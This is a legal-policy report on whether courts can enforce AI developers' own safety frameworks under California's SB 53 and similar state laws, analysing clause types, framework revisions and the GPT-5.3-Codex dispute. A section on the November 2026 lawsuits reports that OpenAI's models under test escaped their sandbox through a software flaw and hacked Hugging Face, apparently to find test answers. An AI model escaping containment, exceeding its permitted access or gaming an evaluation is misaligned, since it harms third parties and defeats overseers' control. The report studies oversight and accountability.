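# Whether courts can judge compliance with AI developers' own safety frameworks

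## What would a court be asked to decide, and has one been asked yet?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its own models. Companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published their own frameworks since 2023, at first voluntarily. In most frameworks, the developer defines a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability. It runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, to find out whether the model has reached that threshold. If it has, the developer must put in place the safeguards the framework sets for that level.

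OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), for example, classifies a model as "High" in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Someone has to judge whether a target is reasonably well defended and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and ordinarily that person works for OpenAI.

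California, New York and Illinois have turned these promises into legal duties by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A judge may therefore have to decide whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself. No court appears to have ruled on that yet. Two lawsuits that reached the San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 raise closely related issues, but both focus mainly on other duties.

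### What the three statutes require

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the act's term for a safety framework.

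The legislature listed the subjects that a framework must cover. Among other things, the developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also describe how it manages risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The legislature did not set the height of any threshold or the strength of any safeguard. It defined only the kind of harm at stake, "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers decide the rest in their own frameworks,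 so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could break.

The company can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires a yearly review, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when they neared certain danger thresholds. A court would first have to establish which version was in force on the day of the conduct.

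A large frontier developer must not only follow its framework but also avoid making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its implementation of the framework or its compliance with it. A parallel rule, which also applies to smaller frontier developers, covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. Both rules have an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions are required, so an honest but careless assurance does not qualify.

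The exception covers only statements. The penalty section separately lists a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" as a violator, and provides no good-faith defence. Suppose a developer sincerely and reasonably believed that it had run every test its framework called for, said so in public, and was wrong. Under the act's text, it would have a defence to the charge of making a false statement but not to the charge of non-compliance. It is less clear whether a court would penalise an innocent mistake, because the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

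New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's model closely. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a framework, comply with it and speak truthfully about it. Its maximum penalties are higher than California's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act imposes the same core duties and also requires outside audits.

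None of the three acts imposes a general duty to be careful. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. KQED notes that its successor, SB 53, passed only after its author softened it to overcome industry opposition. SB 53 requires developers to have a plan, follow it and be truthful about it. A claim that a developer behaved unreasonably must be based on some other law.

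### Who can sue

Only an attorney general can seek the penalties. Under California's SB 53, a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". New York and Illinois also expressly bar private suits, in which someone other than the government enforces the duty. SB 53 has no such express bar, and the omission may matter a great deal because California has an old and unusually broad statute that lets plaintiffs enforce other statutes.

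That statute is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code and forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice. Any one of the three is enough for a claim. Under "unlawful", a plaintiff can sue under the UCL over a business's violation of some other law. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim even though the other law gave private parties no right to sue. A corporation had sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, and the chain argued that the legislature had left enforcement of the criminal statute against such sales to public officials. The court reasoned that the plaintiff was suing under the UCL, which allowed private suits.

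*Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) went further. Customers accused the bank of breaking the disclosure rules of the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed the act's provision for private suits, so the bank could argue that lawmakers had considered private enforcement and rejected it. The court still allowed the borrowed claim, in part because Congress had left consistent state law in place. The working rule from these cases is that a court rejects a borrowed claim only if another provision actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

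SB 53 is better read as not barring a private suit under the UCL. A developer would point to the word "only" in the enforcement clause. It could add that the act lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, so the legislature knew how to create a private suit and did so for one group alone. Both arguments have some force, but "only" governs the recovery of a civil penalty, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the UCL anyway, so the two statutes do not conflict. California's consumer privacy statute, by contrast, expressly says that nothing in it may serve as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law". SB 53 contains no comparable sentence, and its closing provisions make the act's duties cumulative with those under other law and preserve existing remedies. The argument from silence that failed in *Lucky Stores* would probably fail here too, although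 no court has yet had to decide the question.

Standing is the harder obstacle. Since voters narrowed the UCL in 2004, after *Lucky Stores*, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. It is not obvious who loses money when a developer skips an evaluation and nothing goes wrong. A company that pays to clean up after an intrusion meets the requirement if it can trace the intrusion to the broken promise. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim may also meet it. The state's supreme court made standing somewhat easier for advocacy groups in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). It accepted that an organisation can count staff time diverted to fight a harmful practice, as long as the work served an existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit itself.

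A private plaintiff who meets that requirement can win an injunction or restitution but not damages. Borrowing changes only who may bring the case. The plaintiff still has to prove that the developer departed from its framework, just as the attorney general would.

### The two suits of November 2026

Both suits arose from the same incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them so that the result would be accurate. According to OpenAI's account, as KQED reports it, the models were running in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging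 Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently because they reasoned that the test answers might be stored there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

KQED interprets SB 53 as not having required OpenAI to report any of this. Developers must notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The duty to follow a framework has no such exception. Since a framework must cover risks from internal use, an incident too small to report could still reveal a breach of the framework.

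California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the inquiry as covering incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, and mentions broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

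The caption on the first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities have a public nuisance abated. The caption does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents (models acting on their own over many steps) took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The allegation closest to this report's subject is a single sentence in the introduction, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The introduction does not identify those policies or name the Preparedness Framework. A few lines earlier, Bonta accuses the company of misleading customers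 and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also highlights this theme.

The complaint could still rely on SB 53 even though its caption doesn't cite the act, because a UCL claim can borrow violations of other laws. But SB 53 has its own penalties of up to $1 million, compared with up to $2,500 per violation under the UCL. Only Bonta can seek the SB 53 penalties, and a complaint seeking them would be expected to cite the act. A lack of evidence is one plausible explanation for the omission. To prove a breach of a framework, the attorney general needs test results, internal sign-offs and records of who decided what. Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external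 communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged stonewalling as a main theme of the case. If the records come out, Bonta can ask for leave to amend the complaint to add an SB 53 claim.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He also objected that the suit singles OpenAI out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

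Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), they aim to block the companies' development of AI models. The caption of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites only the UCL. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report on a small blog, identifies five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and the development of superintelligence. As of 13 November, no defendant had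 filed a response.

The nonprofits open by contending that the developers "have no realistic plan" to prevent harm, that nobody fully understands how the models work, and that no reliable method of control exists. If they are right, they need not show that a developer broke its framework, and even perfect compliance with every published framework would not help the defendants. The nonprofits also rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". In effect they treat these warnings as candid, whereas Bonta treats OpenAI's reassurances as false. Neither approach requires a judge to examine a framework clause by clause, at least at the outset.

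The nearest thing to a direct accusation came earlier and outside court. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

### Followed, true, or reasonable

In such a case, a court could be asked whether the developer followed its framework, whether its statements about its safety practices were true, or whether its conduct was reasonable. Lawyers and journalists tend to conflate these questions, but each depends on different evidence, and the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

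To decide whether a developer followed its framework, a judge reads the version in force, works out what it required, and compares that with what the company did. The wisdom of the requirement and the amount of harm matter only to the penalty. In the Hugging Face episode, the answer could depend on the word "deployment". Under the April 2025 wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safeguards for a High model are due before deployment, and safeguards during development are mandatory only at a higher level, "Critical". If wording like that governed in July 2026, OpenAI could argue that a model under test in a research environment had not been deployed, so the clause did not apply. Hacking across the internet would then be consistent with that part of the framework, and the attorney general would have to find some other promise in the document, perhaps about internal use or the security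 of test environments.

To decide whether a statement was true, a court would instead compare what the company told people with what was happening, which need not involve a framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that experimental testing took place under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI said that, and if days passed before it noticed that hundreds of agents had escaped, the statement may be false even though no framework ever promised constant oversight. Under SB 53, the falsehood must be material, and the developer may plead reasonable good faith. Under the "fraudulent" limb of the UCL, a public prosecutor need only show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, and does not have to prove intent.

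To judge reasonableness, a court would have to look beyond the framework to what a careful developer would have done, what the precautions would have cost, and how foreseeable the harm was. Bonta's nuisance claim raises this question because California courts ask whether an interference with a public right is both substantial and unreasonable. The repeated assertion that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" also bears on it. Pusateri's remark about other laboratories has some legal weight here, since common practice in an industry is evidence of what is reasonable. It is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or restrain those models through prompts. OpenAI could cite that testimony to show that it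 did what others do, and Bonta could cite it to show that the others are careless too. But competitors' practices would not answer the charge that OpenAI broke its own framework, unless the framework refers to them.

A developer can comply fully with an undemanding framework and still act unreasonably, while one that acts with great care can breach a demanding framework by replacing a promised evaluation with a better one. Of the two, SB 53 exposes only the second to a penalty, which gives every developer a reason to promise less.

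The allegation that OpenAI disregarded "its own internal policies" could be relevant to any of the three. If the policies form part of the published framework, disregarding them violates SB 53. If they are unpublished manuals or engineering rules, SB 53 does not penalize the breach itself, and the attorney general would have to use it as evidence that public assurances were untrue, or that OpenAI knew what a careful company would do and did not do it.

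## Which promises in the frameworks can be checked?

Even whether a policy is part of the published framework can be disputed, because OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two documents on catastrophic risk. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. Its better-known Preparedness Framework remains in use and covers practices beyond what the law requires. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic similarly announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for the act, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

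Going by those labels, a developer that breaks the Preparedness Framework or the RSP does not automatically violate SB 53. A plaintiff could argue that the act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and that the RSP fits this definition whatever Anthropic calls it. The argument is stronger against OpenAI, which says its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of its deployment governance. A court would probably still start from the document the developer designated as its SB 53 framework, and treat the other as a public statement that must not mislead.

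This changes the analysis of the Hugging Face episode, because the designated document in July 2026 was the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI applies the risk assessment in that document to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". A security measure listed elsewhere in the document fits the facts better: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic). OpenAI could say that it kept this promise, since the models ran in a sandbox with a single route out. It could also say that the measure appears under the heading of insider threats and concerns staff. The attorney general would want the network configuration to find out how restricted that route was.

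### Five kinds of clause

The current safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta contain five kinds of clause: those that promise an act that either happens or does not, set a quantity or date, describe a capability threshold in words, require safeguards that someone must judge sufficient, or reserve discretion to the developer. What a plaintiff would need to prove a breach depends on the kind of clause.

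Promises to perform an act are the easiest to check. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), Meta promises, "We will publish a preparedness report for each closed or open Frontier AI release". The release date and the absence of a report would prove a breach, and both are public. But Meta also allows itself to publish "in a timely manner" and includes the words "as appropriate" in its list of occasions for a report, so a breach is easier to prove when a report is missing than when it is late.

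Other promised acts leave records inside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must approve the choice of external reviewers. An email or minutes would show whether it did. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company releases a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". A judge may be unable to say whether the risk was acceptable, but can compare the dates of the determination and the release. The determination is hard to find, however, because Google does not name the body that makes it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls the new governance section "thin".

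Promises that specify quantities or dates are almost as easy to check. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A court could prove a breach from the publication dates on Anthropic's website. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, which a court could check against a distribution list. OpenAI commits to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months.

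Anthropic has already reported such a breach. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed its own lapses (Anthropic 2026). It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic concluded that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. If SB 53 had been in force and the RSP had been the designated framework, the three-day delay would have been the easiest lapse to prove, though probably the least important.

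The same review explains why so few numbers about danger remain in the frameworks. Anthropic had promised evaluations with a safety buffer, so that a model could grow sixfold in effective scale (computing power adjusted for better methods) before it reached a dangerous threshold. It dropped the figure after finding that its techniques could not predict this confidently. Developers can't yet measure how close a model is to causing a catastrophe as reliably as they can count days or employees.

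Some goals with target dates are not binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that works at least as well as the combined efforts of its outside testers. Anthropic reported that it finished on 6 October 2026. Missing the date would not have broken a promise, because the RSP describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic would only have had to report the failure.

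Capability thresholds defined in words take far more evidence to check. A model reaches Google's cyberattack threshold if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" (extra help) in major attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". To prove that Google missed a model crossing this threshold, a plaintiff would need the test results, the internal "alert thresholds" that Google sets as early warnings, the memos in which staff interpreted the results, and an expert to explain why that interpretation was wrong.

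OpenAI's internal warning scores could matter more than the published text of its framework. The company uses proxy evaluations, which measure a substitute for an ability that nobody can measure directly, and it sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. The framework does not include those scores, but a plaintiff could demand them in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A document showing that a model reached such a score and that nobody looked further would be about as close to a numeric violation as these frameworks allow. If staff did look further, a violation would be much harder to prove, because OpenAI describes the final determination as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

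Developers have also begun to act on thresholds they cannot prove a model has crossed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty in February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research but admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A plaintiff could use OpenAI's caution over Astra to ask why the company was less cautious over some other model. But in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says only that it has treated doubtful cases as crossings, and does not promise to do so every time.

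With safeguards, the developer typically promises a result but reserves the right to judge whether it has achieved it. OpenAI, for example, promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless "additional mitigation measures are implemented that sufficiently minimize risk". It also undertakes to keep a written justification for each decision to accept a risk, and this is the key record. If there is no justification, or if the safety staff wrote that the safeguards were inadequate and the company released the model anyway, a court could decide most of the case from the documents. It is more likely that a justification exists and reaches the conclusion that suits the company, but is arguably wrong, and a court could not settle that dispute from the documents.

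The April 2025 Preparedness Framework had the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from that month, notes that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could have promised, for instance, that skilled testers would fail to extract dangerous instructions in a stated share of attempts. Meta's framework comes a little closer to a measurable standard. It requires safeguards that reduce a dangerous model's risk to that of a "moderate or lower" one, and requires that someone define, implement and validate them first. Whether anyone validated the safeguards is a question of fact, though how well they did so is not.

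Clauses that reserve discretion are the hardest to breach. Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold, but also accepts a model if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". A plaintiff who proved that Google fell short of the recommended level would therefore also need to show that nobody made the alternative assessment, or find messages suggesting that nobody believed it. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it would not breach that clause by consulting none.

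Meta's main exception applies at its "critical" level, where it promises controls to prevent theft of or tampering with model weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The corresponding promise at the lower "high" level has no such qualification, so, read literally, the framework gives a weaker guarantee for the more dangerous model. The evidence of what was practicable would be budgets and engineering estimates, nearly all of which Meta would hold. How much weight a judge would give to the discretion Meta reserves for itself depends on the rules for interpreting unclear text.

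### How a threshold can move under a model

Developers present their frameworks as provisional, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists later revision among their shared features. A developer may change a threshold because it learns more about the danger, because a competitor acts, or because the original wording proves ambiguous.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research originally had more than one possible meaning. The RSP of February 2026 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to the overall pace of progress or only to researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic chose the overall pace. A footnote in the current version gives the arithmetic. If hardware spending and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, effective scale grows by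 a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

On 8 July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools keep progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing for other reasons. Suppose that AI doubles the output of Anthropic's researchers in a year when chips are scarce, so that effective scale still grows only ninefold. The model has crossed the threshold on one reading of the February text, but not under the July text. Anthropic's reason was sensible, since it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. Still, a plaintiff whose case relied on that reading of the February text would have lost the case in July.

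### An amendment that loosened a commitment

The February 2026 version of the RSP also made a much larger change. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarised the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. In the new version, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and placed the most demanding safety standards among the recommendations. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

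Anthropic kept a duty to delay, but on narrow conditions. One applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model capable of automating AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. To prove a breach, a plaintiff must now first show what Anthropic knew about its competitors, whereas the old promise required proof that the safeguards were inadequate.

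The same rewrite added promises that are easy to check. It introduced the regular Risk Reports, and the current text also provides for a third-party review, roughly every year, of whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. So the amendment weakened the central commitment but probably increased the share of the policy that an outsider could verify. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points seem right. Even if the change was honest, though, it removed the clause that a plaintiff would most want a court to enforce.

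OpenAI had made a comparable change in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. After the change, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the same revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The two accounts are compatible, since a developer can require better safeguards while releasing models it would once have held back. But anyone who relied on the announcement alone could miss that OpenAI would now consider releasing riskier models.

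### Which version governs

SB 53 lets a developer make changes like these if it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The developer needs no approval, and the act neither defines "material" nor sets a test for whether the reasons are good. This fits the purpose of the bill, which the California State Assembly committee that analysed it called a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. The duty to publish is at least easy to enforce, and the law firm Steptoe gives failure to publish or update a framework as an example of a violation that could bring a penalty.

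The act does not specify which version of a framework applies when a model's training and release span several. OpenAI does not specify this in its Frontier Governance Framework either, although it repeats the 30-day rule and promises a changelog. This is a practical problem. Anthropic (2026) lists five versions of the RSP that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A model that began training on 1 March that year and went on sale on 1 August would have spanned all five. Google amends its framework less often; Google DeepMind lists four versions since May 2024.

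The most workable answer is to judge each act by the version of the framework in force that day. A developer that skips an evaluation during training breaches the version that required it. It can't cure the breach by deleting the requirement before release, because the liability comes from the statute, which the developer can't amend. The version in force on the release date applies to the release decision, and later versions apply to monitoring as they take effect. Under this approach, though, a developer could train a model under a promise not to release it without a certain safeguard, drop the promise, and lawfully release the model the next day, owing the public only an explanation.

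The 30-day period makes this worse. Suppose the board adopts a looser framework on Monday, the company releases a model on Tuesday, and the new text appears on its website three weeks later. The developer would argue that the new text already applied on Tuesday, because the act gives it 30 days to publish a change it has made. A plaintiff would reply that the framework a company must comply with is the one it has published, and that any other reading would encourage backdating. The developer's argument fits the wording of the 30-day rule somewhat better. But it may not be enough, because a company that leaves the old text online while acting on a new one risks making a misleading statement about its own compliance, which SB 53 separately forbids. The board minutes and the document's revision history would show when the change was made. In its RSP, Anthropic avoids this gap by promising to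 publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

### What a systematic scoring found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of framework texts so far. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. In December 2025 they scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria adapt practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

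The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so known methods could have closed much of the shortfall. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest in governance, at 75 and 20 per cent, and narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 39 and 17 per cent. The science is least settled in risk analysis and evaluation, which also contains most of the thresholds stated in words.

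All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm a company will accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so a plaintiff suing one of them might find no internal compliance audit to subpoena. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments, and that the frameworks may work better as tools for internal improvement than for outside accountability.

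The scores measure how closely a text matches a model of good risk management, so the median does not mean that a court could check 18 per cent of a typical framework. A company could score badly with a short list of perfectly checkable promises. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the work that proposed the model. The scoring involved subjective judgment and recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company honoured it. All the scores also predate the 2026 texts quoted above. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the company's new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", and the detailed promises about preparedness reports give that claim some support.

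The frameworks' use of numbers, however, has changed little. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework repeats SB 53's figures for deaths and damage, but these define how severe an outcome must be for the framework to cover it. OpenAI sets no maximum probability for such an outcome, so a plaintiff could not show that it had exceeded one.

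### How much documents alone could settle

A court could probably check between a quarter and a third of the promises in a typical framework from documents alone, including internal ones that it orders the developer to produce. This is a rough estimate from reading the texts, and dividing up the clauses differently would change it. The share would be higher for the RSP, perhaps near half, because much of the current version concerns reports, approvals and reviews. It would be lower for Google's framework.

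The checkable promises are mostly about procedure and security, such as whether the developer published a report, held a review, encrypted the model weights or obtained a signature before release. The promise that matters most to the public is that the developer will not release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Documents could prove a breach if the developer skipped its own assessment or overrode it. If the developer assessed the model but got it wrong, the court would first have to decide what "adequate" means, and would need experts.

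## How would a judge read an ambiguous or discretionary clause?

The accusation that OpenAI violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex came within days of the model's release on 5 February 2026. OpenAI and its accuser mostly agree on what the company did but disagree about what one clause of its framework required. Judges routinely answer such questions about contracts, permits and statutes. Nobody appears to have taken this dispute to court, but enough of the text is public to work out how a judge would probably approach it.

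### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. But the model had reached the warning scores on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, so the company could not rule out that it met the threshold.

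A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the consequences of a High rating, with risks in one column and safeguards in the next. One of the cybersecurity safeguards, which refers to Appendix C.2, is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment". (A misaligned model works against what its developer intended, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.) The item contains no condition other than large-scale internal deployment. But a passage in the risk column beside it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and warns that models able to get past sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without a human directing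 it.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the accusation, reads the safeguard item on its own, so OpenAI owed the safeguards because it rated the model High. OpenAI reads the item together with the risk column. In a note in the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy. It added that it had no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

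OpenAI had been monitoring the internal use of its models for five months, but not in real time, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It would therefore struggle to argue that the monitoring satisfied the clause, so most of the case depends on whether the clause applied.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and was now calling the criterion ambiguous. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Gallagher gives the Midas Project's later account in *AI companies are testing the limits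 of their own safety commitments*, noting that two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, also found the language unambiguous, and that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In March, OpenAI applied the same reading to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* again reported no evidence of long-range autonomy, based on proxy evaluations and on OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, which had shown a limited ability to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal.

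The Hugging Face attack in July revived the argument. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that models that had operated on their own for days plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It promised wider monitoring and said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment in the company's stated approach.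 OpenAI now describes as normal practice something close to what its critics said it was obliged to do in February, but this does not establish that it had that obligation then.

A plaintiff suing under SB 53 would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the legally binding document in February. OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May, so the Preparedness Framework is the likely candidate unless the company had designated another document. For releases after May, the claim would be much weaker because the Frontier Governance Framework contains nothing equivalent to the disputed item.

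### What the words say

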